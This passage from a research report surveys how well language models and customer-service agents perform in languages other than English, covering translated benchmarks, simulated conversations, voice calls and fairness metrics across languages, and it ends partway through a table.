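Yang and colleagues also measured transfer by dividing a model's relative improvement in a new language by its relative improvement in English. This ratio can be misleading on its own, because a small gain from a low starting score can be a large relative improvement. A model specialised in mathematics had a ratio of 2.12 but an average accuracy of 19.4% across four tests, while a general instruction-following model had a ratio of 1.23 and an accuracy of 23.5%. A user would be better off with the general model.

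For *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned more than 400 versions of Llama 3 70B to compare in-language training with transfer between African languages. They used human-translated questions on medicine and everyday reasoning. Fine-tuning a model in the language it was tested in improved results by 5.6% on average across 11 languages, compared with 2.9% when it was fine-tuned in a different African language. Neither figure measures transfer from English, but they suggest that data in one African language improves results in another about half as much as data in that language would.

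The content of the training data mattered even more. Training on only about 200 college medicine questions raised clinical knowledge scores in the same language by an average of 17.4%. But the fine-tuned Llama models did not outperform GPT-4o, which had no such fine-tuning. Using a better general model can help more than training a weaker one in the target language, although a developer who can fine-tune the better model may get both benefits.

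### Post-training and low-resource languages

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This stage, called post-training, relies mainly on high-resource languages. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, studied whether post-training damages a model's grammar. They took pairs of sentences in 101 languages that differed in one word form, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains", and checked whether a model assigned the correct sentence a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%.

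The table gives averages for the largest model in each of six families. The last column, calculated from those averages, is the loss as a share of the score above 50%.

| Text available in the language | Before post-training | After | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 97.9 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 7% |
| High | 93.9 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 9% |
| Middle | 83.2 | 79.0 | 4.2 | 13% |
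| Low or none | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 18% |

The lowest-resource languages lost the largest share of their above-chance accuracy, though they lost the fewest percentage points because they had little above-chance accuracy to begin with. Chen and Jumelet found further support for this larger relative loss when they compared sentences on which the original models had been equally confident. The odds of losing a correct answer were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest-resource group as in the highest.

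Models can largely avoid this damage. The average share lost was 1.4% for TinyAya, a small model designed for many languages, and 30.9% for Gemma 4 31B. Companies do not publish enough about their post-training to show whether the choice of languages caused the difference. The test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, with the models' reasoning modes switched off, so it does not directly measure how much worse a chatbot's answers become. It does show that post-training can undo some of what a model learned about a language, which is a reason to include more languages at that stage.

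### Translating into English at run time

When a model works best in English and is weak in the user's language, translating questions into English first can help a lot. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model judged 17.9% of Romanian claims correctly, and 50.5% after machine translation into English. It scored 80% on the English claims, so translation closed about half of the gap. A Qwen model, which started at 34.2%, improved by only 8.4 points.

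The benefit depends on the language as well as the model. *No One Fits All* (2026) reports that translation helps in low-resource languages such as Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba, but often does little or nothing in high-resource ones such as German and Chinese. A language's resource level predicted the benefit better than translation quality did. Even a flawed translation can help when the model barely knows the language.

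Stronger models seem to gain less from translating through English. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models to translate Kazakh and Mongolian questions into English, answer them in English and translate the answers back. For five models trained mainly on English, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the average score slightly, from 88.2% to 87.1% in Kazakh and from 87.3% to 86.7% in Mongolian. The same models scored 92.2% in English. Two models with more Chinese in their training gained 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. With only 50 questions, differences this small may be due to chance, but the stronger models clearly did not gain much.

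The eighth model, Aya Expanse, is marketed as multilingual, but it scored 82.3% in English and only 15.7% in Kazakh. It often failed in Kazakh because it answered in Kyrgyz, a related language. Translating first raised its score to only 20.0%, since it still had to write the final answer in Kazakh.

Translation can also remove information that a question depends on. In *CulturALL* (2026), which covers everyday situations from different cultures, accuracy was 36.4% with English translations of the questions, 8.08% lower than with the originals. A translator may replace the name of a local dish or custom with a rough English equivalent, so the model answers a slightly different question. A booking system would have a similar problem if the translator changed the name of a hotel, although none of these four studies tested bookings.

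### Whether in-language data is still necessary

The case that transfer and scale are enough is strong when the answer is the same in every language and the language has plenty of text. Small models could already detect intents in French and Turkish almost as well without training dialogues in those languages as with them. GPT-4 then tracked bookings in Hindi and Korean from about a dozen examples, and more recent models scored within about five points of their English results on questions in Kazakh and Mongolian. Writing thousands of training dialogues is probably no longer the best use of money for a company adding Korean to a booking service.

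The case for in-language data is stronger for low-resource languages and for local knowledge. Models often fail to recall in one language facts they know in another, questions about a culture lose some of their meaning in English, and models do poorly on the grammar tests in the languages with the least text. On Alhanai and colleagues' clinical questions, where guessing would score 25%, GPT-4o scored 40.0% in Bambara and 89.8% in English. That model is from 2024, but it scored 87.2% in Afrikaans, so general ability alone did not close the gap in Bambara.

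Part of the disagreement arises because "in-language data" can mean either labelled dialogues or text in general. Lee and colleagues showed that large models greatly reduce the need for labelled dialogues, but those models had been trained on a great deal of Hindi and Korean text. There is much less evidence that scale can make up for a shortage of text. The levelling-off in the Qwen models is evidence that it can't, but this was measured only on facts and in one model family from early 2025. A test of current models on booking tasks in a language like Bambara would be more informative.

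Developers will need test data in the target language in either case. An English test would not have revealed the Hindi spelling problem or the Kyrgyz answers. A few hundred carefully checked dialogues cost far less than a full training set, and without them a developer cannot know whether transfer has worked.

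## Simulated customer-service conversations in several languages

Most of the tests described so far grade a dialogue system one step at a time, and some give it a correct record of the conversation before each turn. A deployed system, however, has to continue from its own mistakes. In 2026 several research groups measured language gaps over whole customer-service conversations, using general-purpose language models instead of small fine-tuned ones. Most of this work adapts an English test called tau-bench.

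### How tau-bench works

In *τ-bench* (2024), one language model plays a customer and another is the agent being tested. The customer model gets written instructions describing what the customer wants. The agent gets a company policy and a set of tools, which are commands for reading or changing the company's database. The test has 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026). A later version added telecom tasks, in which the agent must also guide customers through the settings on their own phones.

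*J-tau*, a Japanese version (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), includes a task in which a customer wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available. The agent has to find the order, confirm that it is still pending, compare the lamps in stock, change the order and refund the difference of 2,698 yen. In other tasks the agent has to refuse, such as when a customer asks an airline to remove a checked bag and refund it, which the policy forbids.

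At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome. The agent succeeds only if the two are identical and its messages included all the information the task required.

Simulated conversations are closer to deployed service than separate scores for intents, slots and replies. An agent that misunderstands a message can ask again and still succeed, whereas that turn would be marked wrong under joint goal accuracy. Replies don't have to match a reference sentence, which avoids the problems with BLEU. A single wrong change to the database fails the task, which is appropriate when such an error can lose a customer their flight.

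The score still misses much of what customers care about. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in the 165 English tasks. Their ratings of the conversations were largely unrelated to whether the database ended up correct.

### Voice calls in six languages

*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on simulated calls. It adapted the English test from *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), in which both sides can talk at once, to Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. Native speakers reviewed each adapted version, and the simulated callers had local names and phone numbers. Five configurations of voice models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families each handled 150 tasks in each of the six languages, for a total of 4,500 calls.

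Success rates in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were within 3.2 points of English. Mandarin was 8.4 points lower than English and Korean 14.7 points lower. A separate analysis of the GPT and Gemini models, which included a second run of each task, found gaps of 9.5 points for Mandarin and 18.8 for Korean, so the gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Ray and colleagues trace much of the loss to the start of the call, when the agent has to find the customer's record. Callers gave their family name first, as Korean and Mandarin speakers normally do, and agents often swapped the family and given names when entering them. Exact lookups succeeded in 81–85% of English calls, 60–74% of Mandarin calls and 26–56% of Korean calls.

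Name order is probably not the whole explanation. Some telecom tasks identify the customer by phone number instead of name and date of birth. If names were the main obstacle, success rates should have been much higher on these tasks. But the Korean rate was only slightly higher (35.2% against 32.0%), and the Mandarin rate was lower (33.6% against 40.8%). This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different tasks.

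Calls also had problems that text conversations cannot have. Agents replied late, failed to reply or failed to stop talking in 46.3% of Korean calls and 27.8% of English ones. They talked over the caller in 90.9% of Mandarin calls and 78.0% of English ones. In about nine out of ten calls in every language, agents reacted to sounds that were not meant for them, such as a murmur of agreement.

Some faults barely affect the success rate. The most common audible error was reading punctuation or formatting aloud. The simulated caller worked from a transcript of the agent's words, so a garbled date could not make a task fail, though it could easily mislead a person. In Hindi, agents with female voices referred to themselves with masculine forms in 49.5% of calls, partly because the researchers had not specified a gender. Grok had the highest success rate in every language, but its calls lasted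 24.7 minutes on average, about twice as long as the other models' calls.

Text systems did much better than voice systems on the same tasks, especially in Korean, where they succeeded 82.0% of the time, compared with 40.9% for voice. The text systems used different models, so the difference is not due to speech alone. Still, the text results show that current models can serve Korean customers far better than the voice results suggest.

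### Translating one part of the task at a time

Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) tested in *SEATauBench* which part of a task causes trouble in another language. They translated the conversation, the tool descriptions, and the policies and database into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2.5 then attempted 278 text tasks three times each. The ratios in the rest of this section were calculated for this report from the published success rates.

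| What is in the target language | Average success | Ratio to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 1.00 |
| The conversation only | 61% | 0.98 |
| The tool descriptions only | 55% | 0.89 |
| Conversation, tools, policies and database | 51% | 0.82 |

Changing the language of the conversation lowered performance by only one point, while translating everything lowered it the most. A company that keeps its records and policies in English might therefore see little loss.

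The fall to 55% with translated tool descriptions is probably misleading, because that average covers two models while the other averages cover three. The missing model seems to be Kimi-K2.5, which did best in English. The other two also averaged about 55% in English. Kimi's success rate was about 78% with translated tool descriptions and 75% with English ones.

The types of error also suggest that tool descriptions are not the main problem. With everything translated, agents skipped a required action about six times per 100 turns and broke a policy rule about as often, but gave a tool a wrong argument less than once per 100 turns. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly to work through policies and records over many steps.

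The table below gives the ratios by language for voice calls and fully translated text tasks. The English voice rate of about 55.6% is calculated from the Korean rate and the 14.7-point gap.

| Test | Language | Success | Ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | Mandarin | 47.2% | 0.85 |
| Voice calls | Korean | 40.9% | 0.74 |
| Text tasks | Mandarin | 58% | 0.94 |
| Text tasks | Vietnamese | 52% | 0.84 |
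| Text tasks | Indonesian | 51% | 0.82 |
| Text tasks | Filipino | 51% | 0.82 |
| Text tasks | Thai | 45% | 0.73 |

All of these fall short of absolute 0.95-equivalence, except possibly Mandarin in text, where the rounded figures are not precise enough to tell. Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi may not reach it either. With English at 55.6%, the threshold allows a gap of 2.8 points, so a language 3.2 points behind would have a ratio of 0.94. The differences for these three languages were not statistically significant, but in a small test that does not establish equivalence.

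### Resource level across 23 languages

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapts half the tasks from tau-bench and three other tests of agents to 23 languages. The 699 tasks include ordering food, planning trips and filling a shopping basket. The languages are grouped into three resource levels, and all five models did worse at each lower level. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts in the high-resource group, 48.1% in the middle group and 44.8% in the low-resource group. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 45.9%, 42.4% and 36.4%, respectively.

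The middle group's ratios to the high-resource group were 0.92 to 0.97, and the low-resource group's were 0.79 to 0.88. Only GPT-5.6 Terra passed 0.95 in the middle group, and no model did in the low-resource group. The high-resource group averages English with six other languages, so ratios to English alone would probably be lower.

Resource level predicts these group averages better than it predicts the result for a particular language. Kuang and colleagues class Chinese as high-resource and Hindi and Korean as medium, but in the voice test Hindi stayed close to English while Mandarin did worse and Korean did worst. Name-order conventions may matter more in that test than the amount of training text. Thai, Indonesian and Vietnamese are also in the medium group, and their ratios in the text tasks ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. Thai has its own script, but Nguyen and colleagues do not think that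 script alone explains the gap, since performance also dropped in the languages written in Latin letters.

The types of failure also differ between languages. Kuang and colleagues had a language model classify 1,600 failed attempts at tasks such as food delivery and travel, 400 each in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Wrong or incomplete results were the most common failure in all four languages, but tool errors and control-flow errors, such as repeating the same step without progress, made up a larger share in Thai and Tamil. Some Tamil attempts failed because the system gave a tool a value in the wrong language. These are shares of failures in four languages, so they do not show how often such errors occur in low-resource languages generally.

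Even when agents succeed, they may need more tool calls in some languages than in others. In one shopping task, Qwen 3.8 Max found the same four products in English and Telugu, but used 25 tool calls in English and 201 in Telugu. The shop's search engine matched words in the query against words in the catalogue, and 126 of the 158 Telugu searches returned nothing. Across all the shopping tasks, 54–69% of searches in low-resource languages returned nothing, compared with 6–17% in English. A search engine that allowed for different wordings would probably remove part of this gap without any change to the language model.

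### Flaws in translated tests

A translated test can make an agent fail when it has done nothing wrong. Yano and colleagues object that machine translation leaves names, addresses and currencies unchanged, so a customer may speak a Southeast Asian language but have an American address and pay in dollars. This makes the conversations unnatural and some tasks impossible.

To check this, Yano and colleagues used Nguyen and colleagues' software to build a machine-translated Japanese version. In one conversation, a customer called Daiki Johnson gave his name in Japanese script, but the database had it only in Latin letters, so the first lookup failed and the agent had to ask for the spelling and try again. In another, the agent gave the Japanese for "no longer needed" as the reason for cancelling an order. The translated instructions listed this reason, but the tool accepted only the English wording,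 so the agent could not cancel the order.

For *J-tau*, the researchers replaced the names, addresses and airports with Japanese ones, converted prices to yen, and had experts correct the translations. The localisation still created new problems. An agent cannot work out the Japanese characters in a name from an email address in Latin letters, so the researchers had to add the customer's name to the instructions for 24 tasks.

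They then had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the cause of each failure. When GLM-5.2 was the agent, the test itself caused 54 failures in 342 machine-translated retail conversations, but only 4 in the localised version. For Qwen3.5-397B the figures were 56 and 6. This is strong evidence against the machine-translated Japanese version, but it is less clear how far it applies to the published Southeast Asian scores, because Nguyen and colleagues describe a program that converts translated values back into English before each tool runs, which should have prevented the cancellation error.

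Their own audit found a similar flaw in 2,849 of 14,890 translated order items, where the product's name did not match the catalogue. They corrected these names for a later release, but the published scores come from the uncorrected version. The mismatches may help explain why retail was the hardest domain for all three models in the fully translated tasks. They don't explain how the languages ranked, since Vietnamese had 820 mismatches and Filipino only 140, yet the two scored almost the same.

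Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the English test's retail and airline tasks were impossible or had no single right answer. The scoring program also dropped conversations in which the agent repeatedly sent empty replies, so the small model Qwen3.5-4B appeared to succeed in 93.3% of English airline tasks when the true figure was 28.7%. Dropping these conversations can widen or narrow the measured gap between languages, depending on which language a model fails to answer in more often.

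The best comparison between Japanese and English therefore uses only the tasks that needed no repair or adaptation, and counts empty replies as failures. The table gives the ratio of Japanese to English success rates.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| LLM-jp-4.1-33B | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
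| Kimi-K3 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

GLM-5.2 reaches 0.95 in every domain, and GPT-5.6 Sol does so in two of three. The exception is airline, which has only 41 tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall there amounts to about four tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, loses a third to a half of its English success rate in Japanese, even though Japanese has plenty of training text.

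Kimi-K3's low ratios come largely from one line in the prompt, an instruction from the original test to produce output in JSON, a format for structured data. After the researchers translated that line into Japanese, Kimi-K3 often sent customers JSON instead of ordinary sentences. Removing the line raised its telecom success rate from 67.0% to 84.8% and its ratio to the English score from 0.75 to 0.95. A reader who saw only the original ratio might have concluded that the model was bad at Japanese.

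*GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test of research tasks that involve no conversation. A machine translator had translated "CUB", the Olympic code for Cuba, as a young lion, so the Arabic answer key was wrong. After linguists corrected the tasks in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese, success rates rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points. The corrections closed between 36% and 87% of the gap with English across the three models and five languages. But only one of the 15 corrected scores, GPT-5.4's in German, reached 0.95 of the English score, and in Arabic more than half of the gap remained for every model.

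Better translation methods can prevent many of these errors. When Kuang and colleagues translated each piece of text separately into Chinese, names or references no longer matched in 8 of 40 tasks. With shared translations, automatic checks and human review, only one task had mismatches. The researchers may have missed more errors in lower-resource languages, because human experts rated only the translations into high-resource languages and a language model rated the rest.

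### How much comes from the simulated customer

The simulated customer also has to work in the target language, and its mistakes count against the agent. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Qwen3-235B simulated the customer and made serious errors in 21% of English conversations and 23–31% of fully translated ones. Yano and colleagues tried the same model as a Japanese-speaking customer and found errors serious enough to affect the result in 42–52% of conversations. They chose GLM-5.2 instead, which made such errors in 18–24%.

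Even when GLM-5.2 played the simulated customer, the customer caused more than half of the failures in some results. When GLM-5.2 was also the agent in the localised retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 36 of the 63 failures to the customer and 23 to the agent. In most of those 36, the customer ended the conversation too soon. The rules about when to stop were in Japanese, so the researchers tried giving the customer those rules in English while it still spoke Japanese. The table shows retail success rates for the three versions.

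| Agent | Machine-translated | Localised | Localised, customer's rules in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 74.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| LLM-jp-4.1-33B | 57.9% | 68.4% | 76.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9% | 75.7% | 75.4% |

The agent and the language are the same across each row, but success varies by 13 to 21 points, about as much as the biggest language gap in the voice test. A gap of five or ten points in a machine-translated test could therefore come entirely from the test and the simulated customer. Machine translation does not always lower scores. In telecom, most models did better in the machine-translated version, probably because its prompt included an instruction to ask customers to operate their own phones.

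The simulated customer seems to explain less of the gap in the voice test. Reviewers listened to 30 calls per language and attributed only 5 of 104 failures to the simulated customer. This finding and the failed name lookups make the Korean gap more credible than most of the others, at least for the voice models tested.

Simulated customers can also inflate an agent's success rate. Zhou and colleagues found that they are more cooperative than people, give more information at the start and rarely object to mistakes. This distorts the ratios to English if the inflation differs between languages, and Seshadri and colleagues found that it varies even within English. On 18 retail tasks, agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with people in the United States who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers predicted the results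 less accurately for the African American Vernacular English speakers. The multilingual tests all used simulated customers, so the gap for people who speak Thai or Korean may be larger or smaller than the tests measured.

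## Question-answering scores across many languages

Simulated conversations take a lot of work to write and check, so even the broadest of those tests covers only 23 languages. Multiple-choice exams take less work because translators only have to translate the questions and a program can grade the answers. Most comparisons across dozens of languages therefore use exams, although a good exam score is only indirect evidence that a chatbot can hold a conversation.

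### Scores as a percentage of English

Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* gives Claude models' results on Global-MMLU, a version of the MMLU exam in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score, which is 100 times the ratio used in absolute equivalence. The table below shows six of the 14 languages that Anthropic compares with English.

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
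|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

With θ at 0.95, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 pass in all 14 languages. Of the cheaper models, Sonnet 5.5 fails in Yoruba, and Haiku 5.5 fails in Yoruba and Swahili. With θ at 0.98, Fable 5.2 still passes in every language, but Opus 5.5 fails in one, Sonnet 5.5 in three and Haiku 5.5 in 12.

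The choice of model therefore matters more in some languages than in others. If a business replaces Fable 5.2 with Haiku 5.5, its Spanish score falls by the same percentage as its English score, and then by a further 1.7%. In Yoruba, the further drop is 11.7%.

Anthropic does not give the English scores on this page, so readers cannot work out error rates. If both models got 90% of the questions right in English, and so 10% wrong, Fable 5.2 would get 11.4% wrong in Yoruba and Haiku 5.5 would get 21.7% wrong. Correcting for guessing would lower Haiku's ratio of Yoruba to English accuracy from 0.87 to 0.82.

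The scores also leave out questions that safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the total for each score. Counting these as wrong could change results close to the threshold. For example, if Opus 5.5 left 1.7% of the Yoruba questions unanswered and none of the English ones, its ratio would fall from 96.3% to 94.7%. All the models ran at their highest reasoning setting, which many live chatbots probably avoid because it is slow and expensive.

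The gaps were much larger a year earlier. In the October 2025 version of the page, Anthropic reported Yoruba scores ranging from 46.1% of the English score for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 78.9% for Claude Opus 4. Haiku 3.5 reached 95% only in French and Italian, and Opus 4 fell below 95% in Swahili and Yoruba.

But the test changed between the two versions. The older table used a different set of translations, made by professional translators from the original MMLU, and the reasoning settings may also have differed, so the two tables cannot show exactly how much the models improved. The change of test is unlikely to explain all of the 41-point rise between the two Haiku models, but it could easily explain a difference of one or two points. Even within the older table, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94.7% in German, lower than in Hindi or Korean, which looks more like noise or a fault in the test than a real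 weakness in German.

OpenAI translated MMLU by machine for the GPT-4 paper. To test its o1 models and GPT-4o, it hired professional translators for 14 languages because it had more confidence in their work, especially for low-resource languages like Yoruba. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o also gave results in African languages. In Hausa, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, rose from 6.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.4% with GPT-4o. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the older model probably often failed to answer in a form that the program could grade. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting rather than better Hausa.

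Google reports one average across languages for each of its open Gemma 4 models. The highest is 88.4%, on a version of MMLU in 14 languages. An average can hide a low score in one language, since a model that scored 90% in 13 languages and 67.6% in the other would also average 88.4%.

A score given as a percentage of the English score is also misleading if the model is weak in English. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 with native speakers of 12 languages on questions about short scenarios. In one scenario, John deceived Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy.

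None of the three models did best in English. DeepSeek-V3 got 75% right in English, 77% in Catalan and 93% in Italian. Catalan passes absolute 0.95-equivalence with a ratio of 1.03, but Catalan speakers got 94% right, so the model's score was only 0.82 of theirs. In Japanese, which has plenty of training text, the models scored between 51% and 59%, while people scored 98%. These models are old, and the questions depend on grammar more than most requests to a chatbot do. Still, comparing a model with native speakers avoids the problem of a weak English reference, though it requires recruiting speakers of every language.

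### One number for many languages

Absolute equivalence gives one ratio for each language. To compare whole models, researchers often combine the scores into a single measure of inequality. The simplest is the gap between the best and worst languages. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is the average difference between two scores divided by twice the mean:

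Gini = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 × L² × mean)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the scores in two languages, L is the number of languages, and the sum counts each pair twice. The table shows these measures for three invented models tested in four languages.

| Scores | Mean | Gap | Coefficient of variation | Gini | Mean × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 85, 80, 65 | 80 | 25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 75 |
| 45, 42.5, 40, 32.5 | 40 | 12.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 37.5 |
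| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

In the first row, the six pairs of languages differ by a total of 80 points. Counting each pair twice gives 160, and 160 / (2 × 16 × 80) is about 0.06.

The second model scores half as high as the first in every language, yet has the same coefficient of variation and Gini coefficient, because both measures divide by the mean. Its gap is half as large, so it looks fairer on that measure. The third model looks perfectly fair on all three measures, but speakers of all four languages would be better off with the first. The last column shows an index devised by the economist Amartya Sen, which reduces the mean according to the amount of inequality. The first model scores much higher than the other two on this index.

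This problem also appears in real results. On a set of knowledge and comprehension tests, Uppadhyay and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.110 for the open model Sarvam-30B and 0.118 for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, so Sarvam looked slightly more equal, but its average score was 0.354 and Qwen's was 0.525. Across all the tests, Qwen scored higher in each of the five resource classes, so few speakers would benefit from Sarvam's greater equality. Part of this equality may come from guessing, because a model that guesses in every language scores similarly in all of them.

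A small Gini coefficient can also hide a large gap between a model's best and worst languages. Qwen3.5-122B had the lowest coefficient on the same tests, 0.064, but its gap averaged 36% of its mean score. But the gap is also a flawed measure, because it depends on only two languages. It also tends to widen as researchers add languages to a test, so a developer can make a model look fairer by testing it on fewer languages.

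### Separating hard tests from badly served languages

All these measures depend on models taking the same tests in every language, which is rarely the case when researchers combine results from several sources. Suppose models average 90 in English on an easy test and 50 on a hard one, for an overall average of 70. Another language is included only in the easy test, where models average 75. Its overall average is therefore higher than English's, although models scored 15 points lower in it on the easy test.

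In their 2025 analysis, Hu and colleagues corrected for this with a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that separates several influences on a score:

s = μ + α + β + u + ε

Here s is the score of one language model in one language on one test, μ is a baseline, α is the effect of the language, and β is the effect of the test. The term u is how much better or worse the model is than average, and ε is what remains unexplained. In the example above, α would be 15 points lower for the second language than for English. The second language's expected score on the hard test would then be 35, and its overall average would be 55.

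Both u and ε average out to zero across language models, which leaves μ + α + β as the typical score. Hu and colleagues call this the performance potential and use it as their estimate of the attainable score. They divide a model's actual score by it to get the performance realisation ratio. The coefficient of variation of that ratio across languages measures how unevenly a model treats them. A model with a ratio of 1.07 in every language would score 7% above the typical model in each, and its coefficient of variation would be zero.

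They applied the method to 1,364 published scores from 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Average ratio | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| text-davinci-003, questions translated into English | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4, questions translated into English | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| mBERT | 1.04 | 0.19 |
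| XGLM | 0.73 | 0.10 |

Translating the questions into English raised both OpenAI models' average scores and made their scores much more even across languages. These are old models, and the Kazakh and Mongolian results suggest that newer ones gain less from translation. XGLM's scores were as even as those of GPT-4 with translation but much lower, so the coefficient of variation still needs to be read alongside the average ratio.

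The correction changed some languages' rankings substantially. Haitian Creole ranked 10th of 53 languages by average score but 34th by estimated potential on a typical test. It appeared in only one dataset, XCOPA, which was so easy that GPT-4 scored 99.6 on it in English. Burmese fell from 31st to 51st, and Bengali rose from 43rd to 32nd.

These positions are probably more accurate, but they depend on the assumption that a language is easier or harder by the same number of points on every test. Japanese came 49th, one place below Quechua, which has far less digital text. This is possibly because some of the tests require a model to label each word, which is harder in a language written without spaces between words. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such interactions between language and test, because many published results lack scores for individual languages. When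 they repeated the analysis on another collection of tests, the 50 shared languages ranked similarly, with a correlation of 0.87.

The ratio's more basic weakness is that it compares a model's score with a potential that reflects existing neglect of the language. For example, Wolof, a language of Senegal, had a potential of 22.9 on a typical test, compared with 77.7 for English. A model with exactly those scores would have a ratio of 1 in both languages and a coefficient of variation of zero, even though its Wolof score would be only 0.29 times its English score.

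If a developer doubled the Wolof score to 45.8 and left English unchanged, the score relative to English would rise to 0.59 and Wolof speakers would be clearly better off. But the performance realisation ratio would then be 2 in Wolof and 1 in English, so the coefficient of variation would rise from 0 to 0.33, which means greater unfairness by this measure.

The performance realisation ratio is therefore a poor measure of fairness between languages. It is better suited to finding languages in which one model performs unusually badly compared with other models. Anyone using the ratio should also publish the potentials, which show how badly models in general perform in Wolof.

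### What predicts a language's score

Uppadhyay and colleagues extended this kind of analysis in *DEPART* to find out why scores rise with resource class and what else affects them. None of their 63 languages came from class 0, which contains most of the world's languages. The table below compares smaller and larger models from the same developer.

| Model | Class 1 | Class 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
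| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.361 | 0.735 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.513 | 0.806 | 0.64 |
| Tiny Aya | 0.288 | 0.658 | 0.44 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.473 | 0.808 | 0.59 |
| Sarvam-30B | 0.244 | 0.448 | 0.54 |
| Sarvam-105B | 0.514 | 0.747 | 0.69 |

In each pair, the larger model loses a smaller share of its score in the lowest class, as in the Claude figures. The ratios are rough because the tests are not exactly the same for every class.

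After accounting for the model and the test, a language's score typically differed from the average by 8 to 9 percentage points. Uppadhyay and colleagues then added facts about each language, such as its script, family, resource class and distance from English in grammar and sound. These explained about 79% of the variation between languages on knowledge and comprehension tests, and 92% on reasoning tests. The 79% figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 57% to 93%. The sample also had many scripts and families but only 63 languages, so some categories may have reflected individual languages rather than a general pattern. A separate method predicted scores in languages not used to fit it to within about 4 points on knowledge and comprehension tests and 7 on reasoning tests, which is better evidence that the gaps are predictable.

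The strongest single predictor of scores was how similarly a model represents a language and English. The researchers measured this by running English sentences and their translations through each model and comparing their representations at the middle layer. Similarity is high if sentences that are close together in English are also close together in the other language. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on knowledge and comprehension tests and 9.4 points higher on reasoning tests.

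This fits the usual explanation of cross-lingual transfer, but it does not prove that raising the similarity would raise the scores. More or better text in a language could improve both, and a language's resource class is too crude to rule this out. English may also not be the only language that matters. Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on how close a language's vocabulary was to Spanish than to English. They did not look inside the models, and Uppadhyay and colleagues did not measure similarity to Spanish, so the two results are compatible.

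The similarity measure requires only translated sentences, which exist for about 200 languages, so a developer could still use it to decide which languages need a proper test first.

### Listed languages and usable languages

Exams cover only a small share of languages, and companies often describe the rest in general terms. Google, for example, says Gemma 4 supports more than 35 languages and was pretrained on more than 140. A model's own answer about which languages it supports is unreliable.

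In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five models to list the languages they support, using 20 wordings of the request. They then asked for a sentence in each listed language and used language-identification software to check each sentence.

| Model | In all 20 lists | In at least one list | Confirmed by a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
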